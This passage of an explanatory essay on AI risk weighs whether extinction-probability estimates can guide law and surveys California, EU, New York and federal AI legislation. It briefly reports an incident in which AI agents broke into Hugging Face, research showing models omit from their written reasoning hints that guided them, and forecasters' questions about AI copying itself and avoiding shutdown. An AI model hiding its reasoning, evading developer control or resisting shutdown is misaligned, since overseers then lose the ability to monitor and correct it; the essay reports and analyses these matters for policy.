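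Future warnings may also be harder to interpret. One of METR's investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI and METR relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to explain what happened. Yet Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which models that had used a hint to answer a question mentioned it in their written reasoning only 20 to 30 per cent of the time. If more capable agents write down less of what guides their actions, investigators will lose much of this evidence.

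There may be no small biological incident to learn from, because the first successful attack could be the catastrophe. The closest thing to an early warning would be to repeat the laboratory trial with each new generation of models, using enough people to detect a doubling of the success rate. That would be slow, since the 2025 trial took eight weeks to run and almost six more months to publish, and the companies had released newer models by then.

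## Whether extinction probabilities can guide law

In the worked example of precaution, an early rule is worth adopting only if *p*, the chance of disaster when nobody acts, is high enough. Many people who warn about AI give their own estimate of a similar probability, *p(doom)*, which is the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. According to Sizzltek wiki's *P(doom)*, the term began as an inside joke among AI researchers and became widely known in 2023.

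Estimates vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99 per cent from Roman Yampolskiy, about 20 per cent from Elon Musk, 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei and 10 to 20 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton. Yann LeCun considers any figure a wild guess, but thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton similarly told CNN that people who offer such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling".

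People also change the figures when they repeat them. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger's estimate of extinction as ">10% within the next decade". The Irish Times gave the deadline as 2030. If the risk were the same every year, 10 per cent over a decade would be about 4 per cent by 2030, so the mistake more than doubles the estimated risk by that date.

### Three ways to support a probability

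Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2024 Normal Tech essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that nobody can support an estimate of the probability of extinction by AI with past frequencies, a tested model or the forecaster's own record, the usual grounds for a forecast.

Car insurers estimate risk from how often similar drivers have crashed. Deciding which past cases are similar enough to count, known as choosing a *reference class*, always takes some judgement. No country had ever left the euro when people feared that Greece would, but a forecaster could compare a Greek exit with past failed negotiations or forced changes of currency. Extinction by AI is much less like anything that has happened. Forecasters have tried comparing it with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that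 none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

A tested model can give a probability for something that has never happened. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to work out how often a catastrophic one should occur. In 1942, scientists working towards the atomic bomb wondered whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, as Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others ruled this out that year by calculating that the reactions could not release energy faster than the air would lose it. Nobody has equations like these for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but these estimates don't show whether people could control it.

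A forecaster with neither kind of support can still point to a good record. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls people with unusually accurate records *superforecasters*. Their skill is well established for questions about politics and world events over a year or two. But few people would believe even an excellent election forecaster who predicted an imminent alien landing, and superforecasters' skill may likewise not extend to extinction.

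A forecaster's track record also reveals little about how well they judge very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1 per cent, even when the true chance is one in a million. If the two answered different sets of questions, telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. These figures exaggerate the difficulty, because a sensible contest would give both the same questions. About 100,000 would then be enough under the first rule, or roughly 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1 per cent. Such a contest is conceivable, but doing well in it wouldn't prove that someone could judge the risk from AI.

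Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an investor can act on a hunch, but a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could reasonably accept. They add that estimates of extinction risk may be too high, because people who believe AI is immensely powerful are more likely to study it. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, arguing that people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. That argument is about fairness and doesn't show that the estimates are too high.

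They republished the essay in Normal Tech in October 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a preface calling the latest estimates "no more rigorous" than those of 2024. They do not object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which is behind the best-known studies of extinction estimates, and both support forecasts that people can check within a few years, such as those of AI's effect on jobs.

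Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction scenarios, calls the forecasts "prophecies" that depend on untestable assumptions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, writes that predictions vary widely "because we are clueless", The Irish Times reports. Yet she thinks the superforecasters' low estimates are probably closer to the truth, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. She also worries that frightened people will hand power to anyone who promises safety.

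In a November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal, two writers who have spent much of their careers criticising environmental alarm object to using extinction as the standard at all. They point out that a nuclear war would be unthinkable even if some people survived. They prefer to examine specific routes to catastrophe and the assumptions behind each one. This approach gives a regulator something definite to investigate, although it doesn't establish how likely any route is.

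Forecasters can at least build a record by predicting smaller disasters. Harford describes a project involving Tetlock that uses AI systems to predict losses caused by AI, from a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to a tenth of the world's population. The predicted chance of the largest disaster is less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. People will be able to check the predictions about smaller losses, and the results may help them judge the predictions about larger ones.

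### What the estimates are and how people made them

The most careful attempt to estimate the risk of extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war. They debated for months and could earn money by persuading one another. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert at 3 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25 per cent or less, and another quarter gave 12 per cent or more.

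AI Impacts, a research group, instead surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. Its surveys are much larger, with 2,778 respondents in 2023, but require less thought from each respondent. Only about 15 per cent of the people invited that year took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. The answers also depended on the wording. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, but 10 per cent when the question specified that this would happen because people could not control AI. Losing control is only one way such a disaster could happen, so the second figure should not have been higher.

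Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces a December 2024 survey of researchers with a median estimate of 10 per cent. The latest figures in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers a survey of the institute's expert panel in May and June.

| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Period | Estimate | Source |
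|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% | Rosenberg and colleagues |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Human extinction | By 2100 | 3% | Rosenberg and colleagues |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Within 100 years | Median 5%, mean about 14% | AI Impacts; Sizzltek wiki for the mean |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2024 | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | Not specified | 10% | Hanania |
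| Expert panel in 2026 | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | More than 10% | Harford |

Hubinger's estimate is more extreme than it looks beside the others, because he thinks AI is about as likely to kill everyone within a decade as the expert panel thinks it is to kill a tenth of humanity by the end of the century if progress is rapid. The table also compares a group's median with the estimate of one man, who didn't explain in his post how he reached it. Hegemon's *We’re all going to die?*, an essay on international politics, accepts percentages like these as long as readers treat them as personal confidence levels rather than lottery odds.

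### Two months of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute tried to find out why informed people disagreed so much. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues had them read background material, debate online and hold video calls with people from the other group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31 hours.

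The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Of the six people in the worried group who lowered their estimates, three cited how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI. Persuasion by the sceptics was not the main reason for the fall. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between them.

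The researchers also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A yes would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theory, and a no would reassure the others. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The Hugging Face break-in came closer to demonstrating these abilities than anything in 2023, but it did not settle the question.

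A person's estimate today should equal the average of what they expect to believe later, so someone who puts the probability of extinction at 0.1 per cent should see at most a one in ten chance of ever raising that estimate to 1 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that if a single question could resolve most of a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already.

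Longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would surpass human mental performance in nearly all economically important work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the worried group saw a 40 per cent chance. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps.

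The study had only 22 participants, whom the institute chose because they disagreed. Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, also recommended many of the worried participants. The results are weak evidence of how common either view is, but they suggest that more debate will not produce an agreed probability for legislators to use.

### What it means to underestimate AI progress

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Across four measures of that progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, compared with the experts' 24.6 per cent. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the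 superforecasters had thought 2.3 per cent likely and the experts 8.6 per cent.

Across all subjects, however, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that anyone who does rely on these estimates should prefer the superforecasters'. The institute also found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimate of extinction risk.

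Underestimating AI progress does not by itself mean that the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is far too low. The chance that a very capable AI system causes extinction is the chance that someone builds it multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. Underestimating progress mainly affects the first chance, through errors about whether and when someone will build the system. Suppose a sceptic gives a 90 per cent chance to powerful AI by 2100 and a 0.12 per cent chance to an existential catastrophe that only such AI could cause. Even if powerful AI became certain, the second figure would rise only to 0.13 per cent.

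Powerful AI that arrives early may also be more dangerous, since people have less time to prepare. The expert panel's estimates for 2100 were five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. The superforecasters' mistake is therefore a good reason to trust their low estimate less, but it doesn't show how much higher the estimate should be.

### When the number changes the decision

Judges and regulators often act without reliable probabilities. American judges approve searches on "probable cause" without assigning it a percentage, and the Federal Reserve tests whether large banks could survive a hypothetical recession without estimating how likely one is. A risk researcher quoted in Marcus's newsletter argues that p(doom) matters only in relation to specific decisions. On this view, a legislator needs to know only whether the risk exceeds the threshold at which a particular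 rule becomes worthwhile.

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that many risk frameworks treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". It also describes a survey of 272 experts who, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), put the chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm within five years at one in five. That estimate seems well above the 10 per cent threshold, but it includes gaining a dangerous capability, which is not yet a catastrophe.

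The worked example of precaution provides a threshold for any rule. Early action pays if

*p* > *c* / ((1 − *q*)*rL*).

The table keeps the earlier loss, *L*, of 1,000 and an even chance of a warning, *q*. It uses the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent, the AI experts' 3 per cent and Hubinger's 10 per cent, without adjusting for the different periods they cover. The costs and effects are again only illustrative.

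| Measure | Cost, *c* | Share of risk removed, *r* | Threshold for *p* | Worthwhile at 0.38%? | At 3%? | At 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The rule in the earlier example | 1 | 0.3 | 0.67% | No | Yes | Yes |
| A pause that removes the whole risk | 20 | 1 | 4% | No | No | Yes |

Legislators could adopt incident reporting without deciding which of the three estimates is right. A pause is worthwhile only if the highest estimate is right. One sceptic in the 2023 study said that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying is 1 per cent or 25 per cent. With these numbers, that is true of the two cheaper measures but not of the pause.

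Sceptics answer that a threshold is useless if *p* could be anything. At the end of the 2023 study, participants' estimates ran from one in a million to 55 per cent, which covers every threshold in the table. The size of the loss, *L*, is just as disputable. If *L* were ten times larger, the threshold for a pause would fall to 0.4 per cent, low enough for the AI experts' estimate to justify one.

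A defender of using extinction probabilities in law could average over the uncertainty. A legislator who thinks Hubinger's 10 per cent has a one in ten chance of being right, and that there is otherwise no danger, should use 1 per cent. That would justify the two cheaper measures but not a pause. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the one in ten is also a guess. They are right, and a legislature that imposed a pause based on that guess could offer little justification to the people who bore the cost.

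But a low estimate doesn't justify doing nothing either. Aryeh Englander pointed out in a comment on AI Snake Oil, where the essay first appeared, that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary. Relying on a low estimate can also be circular. In the worked example, *p* is the chance of disaster if nobody acts, but as a reader of Hanania noted, a forecaster may give a low figure because they expect governments to act. The three worried participants who lowered their estimates when governments began to respond were reasoning this way. If a legislature decided not to regulate because of such figures, it would remove one of the reasons they were low.

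Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worth having even if the risk of extinction were negligible. In the worked example, this means subtracting a rule's ordinary benefits from its cost, *c*. If incident reporting prevented enough fraud, hacking and faulty decisions to offset *c*, its threshold would fall to zero and nobody would need to agree on *p*. A pause would be much harder to justify this way, because its ordinary benefits are unlikely to match the cost of stopping development.

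## What legislatures have regulated

In 2025 California passed laws on both catastrophic risk and present harms, which suggests that lawmakers can address one without neglecting the other. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which covers frontier models, on 29 September and SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, on 13 October.

### A law on companion chatbots

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to anyone who offers Californians a companion chatbot, meaning an AI system that responds in a human-like way, can keep up a relationship over many conversations and can meet a person's social needs. It exempts customer service bots, simple voice assistants, and video game characters that cannot discuss subjects such as self-harm. It applies regardless of the model's size, so a start-up with a small model has the same duties as a large company. ChatGPT probably counts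 too, because the bill exempts work tools only if people use them for nothing else.

Before its chatbot can talk to anyone, an operator must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the details. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say that it is not human. At least every three hours, the operator must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break, and it must take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from showing them sexual images. From July 2027, operators will also report each year how many crisis referrals they have made.

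Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Victims don't have to prove the exact size of a loss or wait for a regulator to act. But they must still show that the violation caused an injury, which is hard in cases of suicide.

Built In, a technology news site, attributes the law's passage to the deaths of several teenagers who had used services such as ChatGPT and Character.AI. The causes of those deaths were still in dispute when legislators acted. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis prepared for the final votes, describes the law's aim as reducing emotional manipulation, especially in how chatbots respond to suicidal thoughts.

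According to another analysis by the California Legislature, amendments replaced outside audits with companies' own reports, and the bill lost some supporters as a result. The special protections for minors apply only if the operator knows a user's age, which gives it a reason not to find out.

### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a failed bill that Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, proposed in 2024. SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models write plans for preventing catastrophes and send them to the state's attorney general. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would also have had to be able to switch off any model they controlled, and that the attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would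 also have placed duties on companies that supplied computing power for training and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the system. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the state Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9.

Some opponents thought the bill focused on the wrong risks. Zoe Lofgren, one of the Democrats in Congress who wrote against it, complained that it was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. Business groups worried more about its economic effects. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), thanked Newsom for vetoing the bill, saying it would have stifled innovation.

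In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) took the danger seriously, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before protecting the public. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and size, which would leave out dangerous smaller models and impose strict rules on large ones even for trivial uses. He wanted the law to consider whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, which is close to what supporters of use-based regulation recommend.

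He also noted that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks. His message does not suggest that he vetoed the frontier bill so that he could sign the others.

### What SB 53 kept

Wiener tried again in 2025. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* explains that he rewrote SB 53 to follow the expert report on frontier AI by Bommasani and colleagues. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first frontier AI safety law in the United States.

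The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, including any later adjustments to it. Most of the duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must:

- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it;
- publish a summary of their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model;
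- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models inside the company;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The law also protects employees who report dangers. Only the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the rules, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. One such penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for OpenAI.

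SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe than most writers on AI risk do, and someone who thinks AI could not cause human extinction could still support every part of its definition. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, as an airliner crash can, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon such as a pathogen, carried out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's control. The definition excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere, so it focuses on what a model adds to their ability to cause harm.

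SB 53 rested on a different kind of evidence from SB 243. Its findings cite the expert report, testimony at legislative hearings and "concern" about what advanced systems might do, but no deaths. They also note that the major developers already published safety plans voluntarily, though not all in enough detail. Legislators thus had good evidence that they were not getting the information they would need to judge whether a catastrophe was coming, even though they had little evidence that one was.

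SB 53 kept the earlier bill's written safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It dropped the requirement that developers be able to switch off their models, the duties on suppliers of computing power, the Board of Frontier Models and the liability for harm. It also kept a threshold based on computing power, even though Newsom had criticised that feature most. Perhaps the expert report gave him the evidence he had asked for. But the bills differed most in how much they required of companies, and this probably mattered more to him than the threshold.

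The reporting duty is so narrow that a company could leave even a clear warning unreported, as the break-in at Hugging Face illustrates. Nobody died and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only under a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The outside investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, so OpenAI could have argued that the clause did not apply. Even if OpenAI had filed a report, the public would not have seen the report, because the law keeps these reports confidential and requires only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

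Neither the frontier law, SB 53, nor the chatbot law, SB 243, requires outside audits, though earlier proposals did. SB 1047 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, whereas SB 53 only makes them describe how they use outside assessors. Legislators removed the audits from SB 243 during the same session. SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the state certify AI systems, and given certified developers some protection in court. The loss of audits on both subjects counts against the claim that concern about catastrophe weakened the chatbot law, since the frontier law should then have come out stronger.

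Newsom rejected stricter rules on present harms that autumn. He vetoed a bill that would have barred children from using companion chatbots unless the operator could rule out certain dangers, because he thought it might amount to a complete ban for minors. He also vetoed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to fire or discipline people. Lawmakers revived that idea in 2026. A believer in the distraction argument could point out that he had just signed SB 53, but he objected that the bills he vetoed were too broad, much as he had objected to SB 1047.

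### Two sets of rules in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, covers both present harms and frontier risks. It classes certain uses of AI as *high-risk*, including some in employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Before selling a system for one of these uses, a company must assess the system's risks, check its data for bias, and make human oversight possible. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they built them. Developers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce large-scale dangers, such as loss of control, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

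The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as scheduled. Most of the high-risk duties were due to begin the same day, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those for uses such as hiring and policing by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It also gave companies another year, until 2 August 2028, to comply with the rules on AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not defer the duties on general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) explains.

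Europe can now enforce its rules on frontier models while job applicants wait for protection from biased software, which appears to fit the distraction argument. But the European Union attributed the delay to the late arrival of both the technical standards that companies need to comply and the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Private standards bodies write the standards, and each country sets up its own authorities, so neither delay came from the officials who supervise frontier models. Those officials work at the Commission's AI Office and had a code of practice ready by July 2025. The European Commission also justified its proposal by the need for competitiveness and lighter regulation, which have little to do with fear of extinction.

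*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives some grounds for believing the official reasons for the delay. The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to start once it decided that standards were ready. The member states and the European Parliament insisted on fixed dates instead, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had wanted to abandon the duties quietly. Concern about catastrophe may still have caused part of the delay. The Commission also had to write guidance on high-risk uses, which was late, and it may have moved people from that work to the code of practice for frontier models. Records of what its AI staff worked on would settle the question.

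From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. Lawmakers adopted the ban about six months after Grok users flooded X with such images, so they were able to act on a present harm while frontier rules were taking effect. A smaller change lets more companies use sensitive personal data, such as records of ethnicity, to find and correct bias.

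The ban covers software designed to make these images and can also cover general image generators. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a company breaks the law if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant modification and lacks adequate safeguards. Regulators can therefore act against a badly protected product before it harms anyone. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep "nudification" apps off their services.

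The AI Office will enforce part of this ban as well as the rules on frontier models. If it doesn't have enough staff for both, Europe may still have to decide which to put first, a choice its legislators avoided.

### State laws and federal attempts to override them

Few American state laws concern frontier models. Curl and Rozenshtein counted nearly 150 state AI laws for 2025, and almost all of them must have dealt with something else, because SB 53, the country's first frontier safety law, passed only in late September. Frontier bills have therefore not dominated state legislatures' agendas. But many of the laws may be minor, so the count is not evidence that states protect people well from present harms.

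New York followed California with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a serious incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In 2026 Connecticut passed SB 5, a broad AI law, although a technology trade group had asked the governor to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

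In 2024 Colorado passed the country's most ambitious law against discrimination by algorithms, but in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original law, and Colorado rewrote it before any court ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, thinks the new version removes many important safety and testing requirements. The change is probably the biggest American setback for a law on present harms, and the pressure for it came from people who wanted less regulation, not from campaigners who wanted the state to concentrate on the risk of extinction.

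A Utah bill covering both subjects met the same pressure. HB 286, proposed by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish a safety plan for their frontier models and a child protection plan for their popular chatbots. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill, including its child protections, died in the Senate.

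Congress has passed a law on one present harm. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a victim asks. Congress has passed no similar law for frontier models, and the federal government has relied instead on presidential orders and companies' promises. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models an important step. In September, leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House accepting voluntary controls and audits, and a company that broke its promises would risk its reputation but not a fine.

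The federal government has put more effort into overriding state laws, which is called *preemption*. Trump's December 2025 order directed federal lawyers to challenge these laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission had no authority to do this.

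In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have blocked state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze. The pair's next bill, the FRONTIER Act, was narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but would keep state rules on how people use AI and on protecting minors. California could therefore keep SB 243 but might lose much of SB 53. The bill would mostly restrict laws on catastrophic risk, whereas the executive branch has mostly attacked a law on present harms.

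The November 2026 midterm elections may change the direction of the FRONTIER Act. Democrats won both chambers, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her version would also make companies disclose and audit their use of AI to build new AI. Obernolte has not agreed to these changes.

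At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia suggested leaving children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and having Congress deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). No single legislature would then have to choose between addressing present harms and catastrophic risks. However, this division would leave nobody in charge of frontier models if Congress overrode the state laws and then did little itself.

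### Laws by target and timing

The table sorts the main measures by what they target and by whether companies or individuals have duties before or after a harm occurs.

| Measure | Target | Before harm | After harm | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (United States) | Intimate images, including deepfakes | Websites set up a way to request removal | Removal within 48 hours; criminal penalties | In force |
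| SB 243 (California) | Companion chatbots | Crisis protocol, notices and breaks for minors | Victims can sue | In force |
| EU AI Act, intimate image ban | Sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | Adequate safeguards | Correction of misuse; fines | In force since 2 December |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Hiring, credit, policing and similar uses | Risk assessment, bias checks and human oversight | Incident reports; fines | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
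| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Mainly frontier models | Documentation, testing and risk reduction | Incident reports; fines | Enforceable since August |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier models | Published safety plan and risk summaries | Incident reports | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier models | Published safety plan | Incident reports within 72 hours | Starts January 2027 |
| SB 1047 (California) | Frontier models | Safety plan, audits and ability to switch off | Liability for harm | Vetoed in 2024 |
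| White House accord (United States) | Leading AI companies | Internal controls and outside audits | No legal penalty | Voluntary |

Lawmakers have taken a precautionary approach to both kinds of danger. Only the Take It Down Act relies mainly on action after someone is hurt. The laws on chatbots, hiring software and image generators require companies to act before harm occurs, as the frontier laws do.

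California and the European Union have regulated both present harms and frontier risks, which counts against the strong claim that a legislature can do only one. Congress has passed no frontier law, yet it still has not passed a general law on discrimination by algorithms. But governments that like to regulate AI tend to pass laws of every kind, and this could hide cases where work on frontier risks partly displaced work on present harms. For example, California might have passed a stricter chatbot law if it had never debated SB 53. The main setbacks seem to have had other causes, though. Federal pressure set back Colorado's law and Utah's bill, a veto stopped SB 1047, and late standards and a wish for lighter regulation set back Europe's high-risk rules.
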